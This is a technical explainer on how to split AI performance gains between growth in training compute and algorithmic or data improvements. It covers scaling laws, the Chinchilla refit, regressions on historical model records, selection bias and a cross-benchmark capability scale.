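# Separating scale from algorithmic effects in AI performance trends

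## What is being separated, and in what units

AI systems have improved over the past decade for several reasons. Developers trained them with far more computing power. Researchers found better methods and assembled better data, so each unit of computing power produced better results. More recently, developers have also let trained models compute for longer before answering and connected them to tools such as web browsers. These causes differ in their costs and limits. More computing power takes money and chips, while a better method is nearly free to copy once published. A forecast therefore depends on how much each cause contributed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) addresses the central part of this question, which is how much of the recent progress in language models came from better algorithms in the main training run and how much came from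 larger models and datasets.

### Training compute, loss and scaling laws

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, over a great deal of text, to improve these predictions. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that this takes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates it at about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, with 2 for making the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and 4 for working out the adjustments. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text therefore takes C ≈ 6ND FLOP.

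The standard measure of such a model is its loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A lower loss is better. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², about 13.5%, for the right token.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the loss to scale. The one that most later work starts from comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced a DeepMind model named Chinchilla:

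$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on only D tokens. The penalties shrink as power laws in N and D, so each doubling of N or D brings a smaller improvement than the last, and no amount of scale takes the loss below E. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted the five constants to the results.

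The constants Hoffmann and colleagues printed are not safe to use. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read 240 data points off a published figure, refitted the formula and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, where the original paper had printed 1.69, 406.4, 410.7, 0.34 and 0.28. Some of the error came from rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The rest came from the fitting program, which stopped before it had found the best values, as the original team later confirmed. Even without the rounding, the original fit implies that Chinchilla should have had about 70 training tokens per parameter. The refit implies about 20, which is what Chinchilla had and what Hoffmann and colleagues found by two other methods.

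Kaplan and colleagues had earlier fitted simpler power laws, in which the loss falls as C^−0.050 when compute is the only limit and the best model size grows as C^0.73. With ten times the compute, their fit calls for a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much training text, whereas the fit by Hoffmann and colleagues calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that, in general, the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes with compute as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). Since α and β are nearly equal, the ratio changes little.

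The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that twenty tokens per parameter is the best ratio only when the goal is the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so developers who expect heavy use often train a small one for much longer. The 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 1,875 per parameter. Extrapolating the refitted formula well outside the runs behind it suggests that a model with the best ratio would have reached the same loss with less than a fifth of the compute. An analyst who compares models on training compute alone will mistake the choice to train a small model for longer for a worse method.

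### Measuring a better method in compute

Chinchilla is also a convenient example of how to express a better method in units of compute. Its predecessor, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text; Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the same compute budget, Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, more than 7 points above Gopher. But a seven-point gain on one exam is hard to compare with a ten-point gain on another, or with a reduction of a few hundredths in loss.

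Another way to measure the gain from better allocation is to find the least compute that would have matched Gopher's loss. The refitted formula gives Gopher a loss of about 2.00, and its training run took 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND approximation. The model that reaches that loss with the least compute has about 47 billion parameters and is trained on 890 billion tokens, which takes 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The better allocation therefore needs half the compute, a compute-equivalent gain of 2 at this scale. The original constants, unrounded, give a gain of about 3, so the result depends considerably on the quality of the fit. Ho and colleagues estimate the gain from switching to Chinchilla's rule at 2 to 4, depending on model size.

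Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out a procedure that works for any measure of performance:

1. Train a model with compute C by the old method, as efficiently as that method allows, and measure its performance p.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model with the same compute C and the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to reach p*.
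4. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

In the illustration, the improved model performs as well as a model without the improvement that has five times the compute, so the gain is 5. On a graph of performance against training compute, the improvement moves the curve to the left by that factor. The old method in step 3 is the reference method, and a gain means little unless its author names the reference method used.

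Multiply the training compute of a real model by the gain and the result is its effective compute, the amount that the reference method would have needed to do as well. Suppose that developers quadruple training compute every year, close to the 4.1 that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, take for notable models. Suppose also that better methods and data cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 3 a year. Effective compute then grows 4 × 3 = 12 times a year, and the share due to compute is

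$$\frac{\ln 4}{\ln 12} = \frac{1.386}{2.485} \approx 56\%$$

with the other 44% due to efficiency.

Logarithms are used because the two factors multiply, and under plain subtraction compute's share depends on which factor is counted first. When compute grows 4-fold and efficiency 3-fold in a year, their product grows from 1 to 12, an increase of 11. Counting compute first gives it 3 of the 11 (from 1 to 4), or 27%. Counting efficiency first gives efficiency 2 and leaves 9 for compute, or 82%. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so compute's share is 56% in either order. The length of the period doesn't change the share either. Over two years the factors are 16 and 9, their product is 144, and compute's share is still 56%. Logarithms also suit the scaling law, because with the refitted constants each tenfold increase in well-allocated compute removes about a third of the reducible loss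 (the part above E), whatever the starting point.

The 56% figure is only as reliable as the estimated efficiency factor of 3 a year used to calculate it. With compute growing fourfold a year, an efficiency factor of 2 would give compute 67% of the credit, and a factor of 10 would give it 38%. Published estimates cover at least that range. The 56% is a share of the growth in effective compute, not of exam points or economic value.

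### The sources of gain

Software progress is everything that lowers the training compute needed for a given performance. Many papers, including the study by Ho and colleagues, call all of it algorithmic progress. That term is better kept for improvements in architecture, optimiser and training method, because developers obtain better data in quite different ways, such as paying experts to write it. Anson Ho, the study's first author, later called the broad usage a bit of a misnomer because most of the progress may have come from data. He made this point in a 2026 newsletter essay for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

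A full account distinguishes six sources. In the first example under algorithms, the Transformer is the network design behind most current language models, and the LSTM is the design it replaced around 2017.

| Source of gain | What changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The number of operations in training | A larger model, more text |
| Algorithms | Architecture, optimiser, training method | The Transformer in place of the LSTM; Chinchilla's allocation |
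| Data | What the model trains on | Filtered web pages, problems written by experts, text from a stronger model |
| Post-training | Training after the main run on text | Reinforcement learning for reasoning, training on human preferences |
| Inference compute | The operations a finished model spends on a task | Long reasoning before an answer, a choice among many candidate answers |
| Tools and instructions | What surrounds the deployed model | A web browser, solved examples in the prompt, a program that coordinates several copies |

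The categories overlap, and the terminology makes them harder to separate. Davidson and colleagues use "post-training enhancements" for tools, prompts, the choice among candidate answers and fine-tuning data, which span the last four rows of the table. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one, is also hard to classify. Analysts usually count only the small model's training compute, so the large model's contribution appears as an efficiency gain. Ho's essay adds that distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but doesn't give a developer access to higher ones at its largest budget. Effective compute is supposed to measure that access.

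*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, divides software progress into five categories: improvements to the core learning algorithm, techniques that make long inputs practical, "optimizations" that fit a training run to its hardware, better data, and changes that cannot be expressed as efficiency gains. Gains from the hardware optimizations are easy to count twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their peak speed. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40% until engineers bring it back up to 60%. Someone could record the recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But the recovery also raises the number of operations performed in training, so multiplying the algorithmic gain by the growth in operations would count the same work twice. The resulting error may be small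 in practice, since *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, a LessWrong post, finds that savings in FLOP track savings in training time well and that other software gains look minor beside them.

### Why a time trend cannot divide the credit

Compute and methods improved in the same years, so a graph of performance against time shows their combined effect. Very different splits between the two could produce the same line.

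Suppose the leading models' reducible loss falls by 22% a year while their training compute quadruples. Two different explanations fit this trend exactly. If reducible loss falls with effective compute as C^−0.10, effective compute must have grown twelvefold a year, so efficiency tripled and compute accounts for 56% of the improvement. If it falls as C^−0.15, effective compute grew by a factor of only 5.2 a year, so efficiency improved by a factor of 1.3 and compute accounts for 84%.

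To separate the effect of scale from that of better algorithms, an analyst needs to know how steeply performance rises with compute when the method is fixed. The trend over time contains no information about this, so the analyst has to find cases where compute and method did not change together: small and large models from the same year, models from different years with equal compute, or old methods retrained today at several sizes.

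### Parallel and diverging lines

So far the gain has been a single number, which assumes that an improvement saves the same factor of compute at every scale. Some improvements do, but the following example illustrates one that does not. It uses an invented score, plotted against training compute on a logarithmic axis. The old method scores zero at 10¹⁸ FLOP and gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute.

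One improvement is scale-invariant because it shifts the whole line left by a factor of 3 without changing its slope. Another starts from the same point as the old method but gains 12 points per tenfold increase in compute. Its lead over the old method grows with compute, so it is scale-dependent.

| Training compute of the improved model | Gain, parallel lines | Gain, diverging lines |
|---|---|---|
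| 10²⁰ FLOP | 3 | 2.5 |
| 10²² FLOP | 3 | 6.3 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 | 16 |

A developer who adopts the second improvement once, makes no further algorithmic changes, and quadruples compute every year will show efficiency growth of 32% a year against the old method. Byrnes gives the hypothetical example of a Transformer that is N times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025, with no algorithmic changes in between. Over those seven years, efficiency would have risen tenfold measured against the LSTM but not at all measured against the 2018 Transformer.

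The two measurements are useful for different questions. The comparison with the LSTM correctly measures how much compute the old method would have needed. It is a bad guide to what would happen if compute stopped growing, because this kind of efficiency growth would stop too. That matters a good deal if the largest historical gains were of the diverging kind, as the retraining experiments of Gundlach and colleagues suggest.

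Gundlach and colleagues therefore replace the single multiplier with a function f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. Their definition starts from the old method's budget, while Davidson and colleagues start from the improved model's. The two definitions agree when the lines are parallel. For the diverging lines above, at 10²² FLOP, Davidson's definition gives a gain of 6.3 and Gundlach's gives 4.6, so a reported gain needs to come with a compute budget and the method that budget refers to.

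Related terms do not match exactly either. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, distinguish compute-dependent from compute-independent innovations. Their co-author Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, explains that a compute-dependent advance helps little, or even hurts, at small scale. His example is multi-query attention, which saves memory that small models were not short of. An advance is compute-independent if it already helps at small scale and keeps helping, or helps more, as scale grows. An improvement with a visible lead at small scale that widens as scale grows would therefore be compute-independent in their terms and scale-dependent in Gundlach's. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses a third test, whether the improvement lowers the loss by more at larger compute. This test is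 stricter because the loss curve flattens, so even a constant threefold saving lowers the loss by less and less as models grow.

### What one multiplier leaves out

A compute-equivalent gain is specific to one measure of performance. Davidson and colleagues calculated gains for InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI fine-tuned on examples of people following instructions and on human preferences. The gain was more than 3,900 for following instructions and more than 130 on some other language benchmarks, but there was no gain on many others. An average of these results would not describe the model. Extra training compute tends to help on all kinds of tasks, whereas an improvement such as a calculator helps on tasks that involve arithmetic, so a gain of 5 on a maths test is not equivalent to five times the compute in general.

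Some improvements have no multiplier. Step 3 of the procedure assumes that the old method would match the new one's performance if given enough compute. Byrnes's fifth category consists of changes "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'", in which he includes training on human feedback, long reasoning at inference time, the handling of images and sound, and tools. For some of these the assumption fails, so C′ does not exist. A model that takes in only text cannot describe a photograph at any training budget, and a model without a browser cannot look up this morning's news.

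Human feedback and reasoning training are harder to classify. A small model with such training can match a larger one without it, which is all that the procedure requires, and the InstructGPT figures show that the comparison can be quantified. But Davidson and colleagues could give only lower bounds ("more than 3,900" and "more than 130"), because the improved model still beat a much bigger plain one. Such a bound is consistent with a gain of 5,000, but also with an ability that the old method would never have produced. Growth in effective compute can include a gain of 5,000 but doesn't register a new ability of this kind, so a forecast that extrapolates effective compute alone cannot anticipate the next one.

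## Estimating the split from records of past models

Papers on language models usually report how large each model is, how much text its developers trained it on, and how well it predicts a standard test text. With publication dates, these records are enough for a regression that separates the effect of scale from the effect of date, because the two do not always change together.

### Matching an old model with less compute

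The simplest way to use the records is to pick one well-known model and measure how much compute later methods need to match it. This requires no scaling law. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They re-implemented 15 popular open-source models and found that the best method of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy. The compute required had halved about every 16 months.

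That rate depends heavily on the choice of AlexNet as the target. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, point out that an easy target makes better methods look unimportant, because early methods could reach it with modest extra compute, while a hard target makes them look more important, because early methods might not have reached it with any amount of compute. They calculate that the pace in Hernandez and Brown's data could vary about tenfold depending on the target. Ho and colleagues met the same problem when they tried the approach on language models. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM, an Nvidia model from 2019, halved every 14.9 months, but the compute needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2, from the same year, halved every 5.9 months.

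### Putting the date into a scaling law

Erdil and Besiroglu used models at every level of performance, so they did not have to choose a target. They collected the ImageNet accuracy, training compute, number of training images and date of more than a hundred image classifiers. They fitted a formula in which accuracy rises with compute and data, and in which a unit of either can become more effective each year. They found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every 9 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Nearly all of the improvement was in the use of compute, and the yearly improvement in the use of data was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

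Ho and colleagues extended the method to language models. They gathered over 400 models from around 200 papers and 25 evaluations of their own. About 231 of the models had all the necessary information: size, amount of training text, date, and loss on at least one of three standard test texts. WikiText-103 and WikiText-2 come from Wikipedia, and Penn Treebank is an older collection. The models date from 2012 to 2023 and span eight orders of magnitude in training compute. A few papers contributed many similar models, so the main analysis keeps at most three per paper.

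The calculation starts from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. It replaces the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D with effective quantities that grow with the date Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{g_N (Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{g_D (Y-Y_0)}$$

If D_eff is twice D, a developer at that date gets as much out of a given text as a developer in the reference year got out of one twice as long. Substituting these into the scaling law, and writing t for Y − Y₀, gives the equation for the regression:

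$$L = E + A\,e^{-at} N^{-\alpha} + B\,e^{-bt} D^{-\beta}$$

The exponents α and β describe how fast the two penalties shrink as scale grows. The yearly terms a and b describe how fast they shrink at constant scale. Dividing a yearly term by its exponent converts time into scale, so g_N = a/α and g_D = b/β. Because training compute is about 6ND, the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute from better methods and data, and the time in which the compute requirement halves is

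$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{g_N + g_D}$$

The preprint's fitted values are α = 0.068, a = 0.004, β = 0.040 and b = 0.036, which make g_N about 0.06 a year and g_D 0.90, a total of 0.96. At constant training compute, effective compute grows by a factor of e^0.96, or 2.6, each year, and the compute requirement halves every 0.693/0.96 years, or 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues also repeated the fit on 100 random resamplings of the data and found a median halving time of 8.4 months.

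The records don't support the split that these values imply, with nearly all of the progress in the use of data, the reverse of the result for images. Neither yearly term differs significantly from zero by itself, and the two estimates are negatively correlated across the resamplings. Only their combined effect is reasonably well determined. The regression also cannot separate gains from methods that learn more from the same text and gains from more informative text, so the 8.4 months is an estimate for software progress as a whole.

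### From a halving time to a factor of 22,000

The study's best-known number is an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues calculate that, between 2014 and 2023, better methods and data improved performance as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. (Later papers sometimes give the starting year as 2012.) A factor of 22,000 over nine years corresponds to a halving time of 7.5 months. Compounding over so long a period makes the result extremely sensitive to the rate:

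| Halving time | Factor over nine years |
|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 17 million |
| 7.5 months | 22,000 |
| 8.4 months | 7,400 |
| 14.3 months | 190 |

The top and bottom rows are the ends of the preprint's 95% interval. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive and say that no comparison in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. This is unsurprising, since hardly anyone trained language models on large budgets in 2014. Gundlach and colleagues have since tested the figure experimentally and can account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

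Over the same nine years, training compute grew about a millionfold by the study's estimate. Multiplying this by the 22,000-fold gain from software gives a 22-billion-fold growth in effective compute. On a log scale, compute contributes ln(10⁶)/ln(2.2 × 10¹⁰), or 58%, of that growth. The study's wording is "slightly under two-thirds". On this calculation, compute's lead over software is not large, and somewhat faster software progress would reverse it.

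### Dividing the gain between two models

Growth rates describe the field as a whole. To explain the difference between two particular models, both studies use the Shapley decomposition, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The method treats the new model as the old one with its factors changed one at a time. How much each change helps depends on which changes came before it, so the analyst averages each factor's improvement over every possible order.

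An invented two-factor example shows the arithmetic. It uses perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that spread its probability evenly over 30 tokens would have a perplexity of 30, so lower is better.

| Perplexity | Old compute | New compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old methods | 60 | 30 |
| New methods | 48 | 24 |

The total improvement is 36 points, from 60 to 24. If compute changes first, it accounts for 30 points and the new methods account for the other 6. If methods change first, they account for 12 and compute accounts for 24. Averaging over the two orders gives compute (30 + 24)/2 = 27 points, or 75%, and methods (6 + 12)/2 = 9 points, or 25%. These averages always add up to the total improvement, and they don't depend on which factor is changed first.

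In practice, only two of the four numbers in the example would be known. Nobody trained a 2012 network on the budget of GPT-3 (OpenAI's large model of 2020), so the 30 would have to come from the fitted formula, as would the 48. Averaging over the orders adds no evidence about these missing models, so errors in the fitted exponents would carry over to the shares.

Ho and colleagues apply the rule to pairs of models that were close to the best of their time. The percentages below come from the version published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, except those in the last column, which gives the corresponding software share from the earlier preprint. A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes text one token at a time, and the LSTM is an improved kind of RNN. The dates come from the study's dataset, which puts GPT-3 in 2021.

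| From | To | Larger model | More data | Software | Software (preprint) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 17% | 40% | 44% | 41% |
| RNN (2012) | Transformer (2018) | 48% | 21% | 32% | 33% |
| RNN (2012) | GPT-3 (2021) | 50% | 26% | 24% | 19% |
| RNN (2012) | Gopher (2021) | 55% | 24% | 22% | 22% |
| LSTM (2016) | Transformer (2018) | 83% | 0% | 18% | 21% |
| LSTM (2016) | GPT-3 (2021) | 70% | 20% | 10% | 11% |
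| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 (2019) | 57% | 38% | 5% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) | Gopher (2021) | 62% | 25% | 13% | 13% |

Ho and colleagues summarise their result as 60 to 95% of performance gains coming from scale and 5 to 40% from algorithms, although the algorithmic share in their revised table goes slightly above 40%. For image classifiers, Erdil and Besiroglu had found a larger role for algorithms, between 25% and 71% depending on the pair of models compared.

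The software share looks much smaller after the arrival of the Transformer. This could reflect slower software progress or faster growth in compute. Ho and colleagues favor the second explanation, because spending on compute rose sharply around 2018 while the halving time shows no sign of lengthening after that date. However, the decline may not be real, since Anson Ho does not regard it as robust, according to the notes in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*.

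Ho and colleagues also added a Transformer-specific term to the formula. In the preprint, they estimate the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain at about 7, with a 95% interval of 3 to 46, which is nearly two years of progress at the average rate. As a check, they fitted the formula to only the other architectures. The central halving time was 8.8 months, but the interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time means that methods got worse, so half of the dataset is evidently too little to establish even that there was progress.

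### Why the two versions give different intervals

The abstracts of both versions give a halving time of about 8 months. The preprint abstract gives a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, and the conference abstract gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. The two intervals belong to different estimates, which is why the 90% interval is wider. If both came from the same estimates, it would be narrower than the 95% interval.

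| Version | Formulas included | Median | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Preferred formula only | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 (95%) |
| Preprint | Ten best formulas | 7.8 months | 1.5 to 17.6 (95%) |
| Conference | Preferred formula only | 6.1 months | 3.3 to 11.3 (90%) |
| Conference | A wider set of formulas | 7.5 months | 1.7 to 22.5 (90% or 95%) |

The preprint's abstract uses the first row and the conference abstract uses the last. Ho and colleagues give the last row's confidence level as 95% in the main text and 90% in an appendix. Its wider interval is better for most purposes because it allows for doubt about the formula as well as noise in the data, whereas the first row assumes the preferred formula is correct. However, the fast end of the wider interval is hard to believe. A halving time of 1.7 months would mean that the compute requirement fell by a factor of more than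 130 every year, and Ho and colleagues advise scepticism about such values in a footnote.

Other results changed between the versions. The estimated gain from Chinchilla's allocation rule was 2 to 4 in the earlier version and 1.25 to 1.6 in the conference paper. The preferred formula's halving time fell from 8.4 to 6.1 months, mostly because the fitted exponent for data fell from 0.040 to 0.030 while the yearly term hardly changed. The rate of progress is the yearly term divided by this exponent, so a drop of 0.01 in the exponent raised the growth of effective data from 0.90 to 1.27 a year.

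### Weak points of the fit

The exponents are so uncertain because scale and date are correlated. Later models in the records are mostly larger, so a fit that slightly underestimates the effect of scale overestimates the yearly terms. In an extreme case, Ho and colleagues replaced the separate terms for size and data with total compute and got an exponent of only 0.004 and a halving time of 1 to 5 months. They rejected this formula as unrealistic because it treats parameters and data as interchangeable. It also predicted far worse than the other formulas, most of which are harder to reject.

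They compared fifteen formulas, each with six settings of a penalty that discourages large coefficients, by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. Their preferred formula had a mean squared error of 0.0486, compared with 0.0485 for the best, and several others came close. Formulas that predict almost equally well can imply very different halving times, so the records are not enough to determine which is right.

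The definition of training data has a similar effect. The main analysis counts the distinct text in the training set. Counting every token seen in training, including repeats, gives a median of 3.5 months if the analyst drops models with an unknown number of passes through the data, and 9.1 months if the analyst assumes one pass for them. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho concedes that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind such estimates could change them by nearly a factor of ten.

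Changes in testing can also look like progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of better methods and data lowers perplexity by about 10%. In one experiment they mention, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model cut its WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59, the equivalent of almost four years of progress at that rate. Part of this gain is probably specific to the test, since the test text comes from Wikipedia. They expect such effects in only a small number of models. The length of text that a model can use to predict the next token has a more general influence. They roughly estimate that growth in this length lowered the loss by 10 to 60% as much as all algorithmic progress did. Whether to count this growth as part of that progress is a matter of definition.

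Another assumption is that a year of progress saves the same factor of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues tested formulas in which the exponents change over time. A formula with only this kind of progress predicted about as badly as one with no progress. A formula that also included the constant saving predicted as well as the preferred one, and the constant saving accounted for most of the progress. This is weak evidence against large improvements that depend on scale, because they would be most visible in a comparison of old and new architectures trained with a lot of compute, and the records contain almost no old architectures trained that way.

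### When developers choose their own scale

The formula also treats all developers on a given date as having equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that, taken literally, this would rule out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI in 2025, or xAI having better ones than academia. Such differences are likely to be related to scale, because developers choose their compute and data after learning from small experiments how good their methods are. The differences would be harmless noise only if they were unrelated to scale.

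To see what the connection does, Whitfill simplifies the formula by removing E and the penalty for limited parameters. Let r be the true yearly growth in the efficiency with which developers use data, and let ε be one developer's lead over the average for the date, which is negative for a developer who is behind. The loss then obeys

$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - \beta r (Y - Y_0) - \beta\varepsilon$$

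An analyst who works from published records cannot observe ε and has to fit the equation without the last term. If the developers with the most data also have the best methods, their models have a lower loss for both reasons, but the regression attributes the whole difference to data, so the estimate of β is too high. Too much of the fall in loss over the years is then attributed to the growth of datasets and too little to better methods, which makes the estimated rate of progress too low. If the developers with better methods tend to use less data, both errors reverse and the estimated rate is too high.

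The expressions in Whitfill's proof reduce to a short formula for the estimated rate r̂:

$$\hat{r} + s = \frac{r + s}{1 + k}$$

Here s is the yearly growth rate of dataset size, and k measures how steeply a developer's lead rises with the logarithm of its dataset size among models of the same date. The formula holds if k is above −1. Suppose that s is 1, so datasets grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) each year, and that the true r is 0.45. With k = 0.25, a developer with ten times as much data as another uses it about 1.8 times as efficiently, and the estimated rate is 1.45/1.25 − 1 = 0.16. With k = −0.25, the estimated rate is 1.45/0.75 − 1 = 0.93.

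Whitfill finds almost the same errors in a simulation that uses the real dataset sizes and dates from the study by Ho and colleagues. True progress of 45% a year appears as 16.5% when the correlation between a developer's lead and the logarithm of its dataset size is 0.5, and as 93% when the correlation is −0.5. A data requirement that really halves every 18 months would therefore seem to halve every 50 months in the first case and every 9 months in the second. The exact sizes of these errors depend on how much software quality varies among developers, which Whitfill had to assume.

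Theory doesn't settle which of the two cases is closer to the truth. A developer with a strong data-engineering team probably has both a large dataset and good methods, which would make the correlation positive. But a developer whose methods are good enough to lead the market with a modest dataset has less reason to pay for a larger one, which would make it negative.

One piece of evidence favours the negative case. The exponent β is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, where methods do not vary and selection cannot occur, but about 0.04 when estimated from the historical records. If the true exponent is nine times the historical estimate and the yearly term stays the same, the estimated rate of progress is nine times too high. Whitfill offers this only as a first pass, and it cannot be right as it stands, because selection also distorts the yearly term. The two distortions offset each other,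 so the estimate of β(r + s), the total yearly fall in the logarithm of the loss, is still correct. With the preprint's values and a true β of 0.37, r would be negative unless datasets grew by less than about 12% a year, and they grew far faster. Selection alone would therefore explain the whole gap only if methods had been getting worse.

Some of the gap probably arises because the two exponents describe different quantities. The exponent from the experiments applies to the reducible loss, whereas the main regression leaves out the irreducible loss, E, so its exponent applies to the whole loss, which falls by a smaller percentage. Ho and colleagues doubt this explanation because adding E to the formula hardly changed the exponents. But that fit put E close to zero, while the refit of the Chinchilla experiments put it at 1.82, so this check is weak. They suspect the range of the data instead,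 since about 80% of the models with known compute lie between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, where steep and shallow scaling laws are hard to tell apart.

Collecting more records of the same kind would not reduce the selection bias. It affects almost any estimate from observational data, including those that use benchmark scores instead of loss. Whitfill suggests running experiments in which the researcher assigns the compute or the algorithm, or finding an instrument, which is an outside event that changed how much compute some developers used without affecting the quality of their methods. An unexpected delay in chip deliveries might qualify if the developers did not respond by improving their algorithms.

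## Comparing models on a common capability scale

The loss records that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used end in 2023, and extending them to today's models is difficult. Leading developers seldom publish a new model's loss on a shared test text, and outsiders usually cannot compute it because commercial services do not provide the probability of every possible token. Models also split text into tokens differently, so their loss per token is not directly comparable. Even a complete set of losses would miss much recent progress, because post-training can make a model far more useful without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

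Each benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score, covers only a narrow band of ability. OpenAI's first GPT model and its successor GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is clearly better. At the other end, OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reading. Many benchmarks go from too hard to too easy within a year or two, and some within months, so each gives only a very short series for estimating a trend.

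### Putting benchmarks on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join these short series into a long one. They give each model m a capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope is steeper when the benchmark's tasks are closer in difficulty.

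An invented example shows how to use the formula to compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 2. Model P scores 73% on the easy benchmark. Since σ(1) = 0.73, its capability is 0.5 above that benchmark's difficulty. Model Q scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model R scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one, so its capability is 1.0 above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 0.5 below the hard one's. The two difficulties are therefore 1.5 apart, and Q's capability is 1.0 higher than P's.

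In practice the slopes are unknown too, so Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by least squares. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit. For example, adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty changes none of the predicted scores. To fix the scale, they set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

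On this scale, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65. The capability of the best available model rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), although the pace seems to have roughly doubled in 2024. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of these estimates, in different units, as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, so an analyst can compare the results with both without circular reasoning.

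A single capability number predicts most benchmark scores well, but it cannot describe a model fully. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts for 81% of the variation on average. Anthropic's Claude models do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and several do worse on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern. The yearly trend changes little when some benchmarks are removed. Ho, Denain and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times and found a median trend of 0.54 units a year, with 95% of results between 0.43 and 0.64. This test cannot reveal a fault that most benchmarks share, such as a bias towards mathematics and reasoning, or scores that depend on the prompt and testing software.

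### From capability to an efficiency gain

To bring in training compute F, Ho, Denain and colleagues assume that capability rises in a straight line with its logarithm:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here k measures what a model gains from scale, and b measures the quality of its methods and data. The estimate holds k constant over time, which assumes that all software progress is scale-invariant. Ho, Denain and colleagues did not have enough data to test this assumption.

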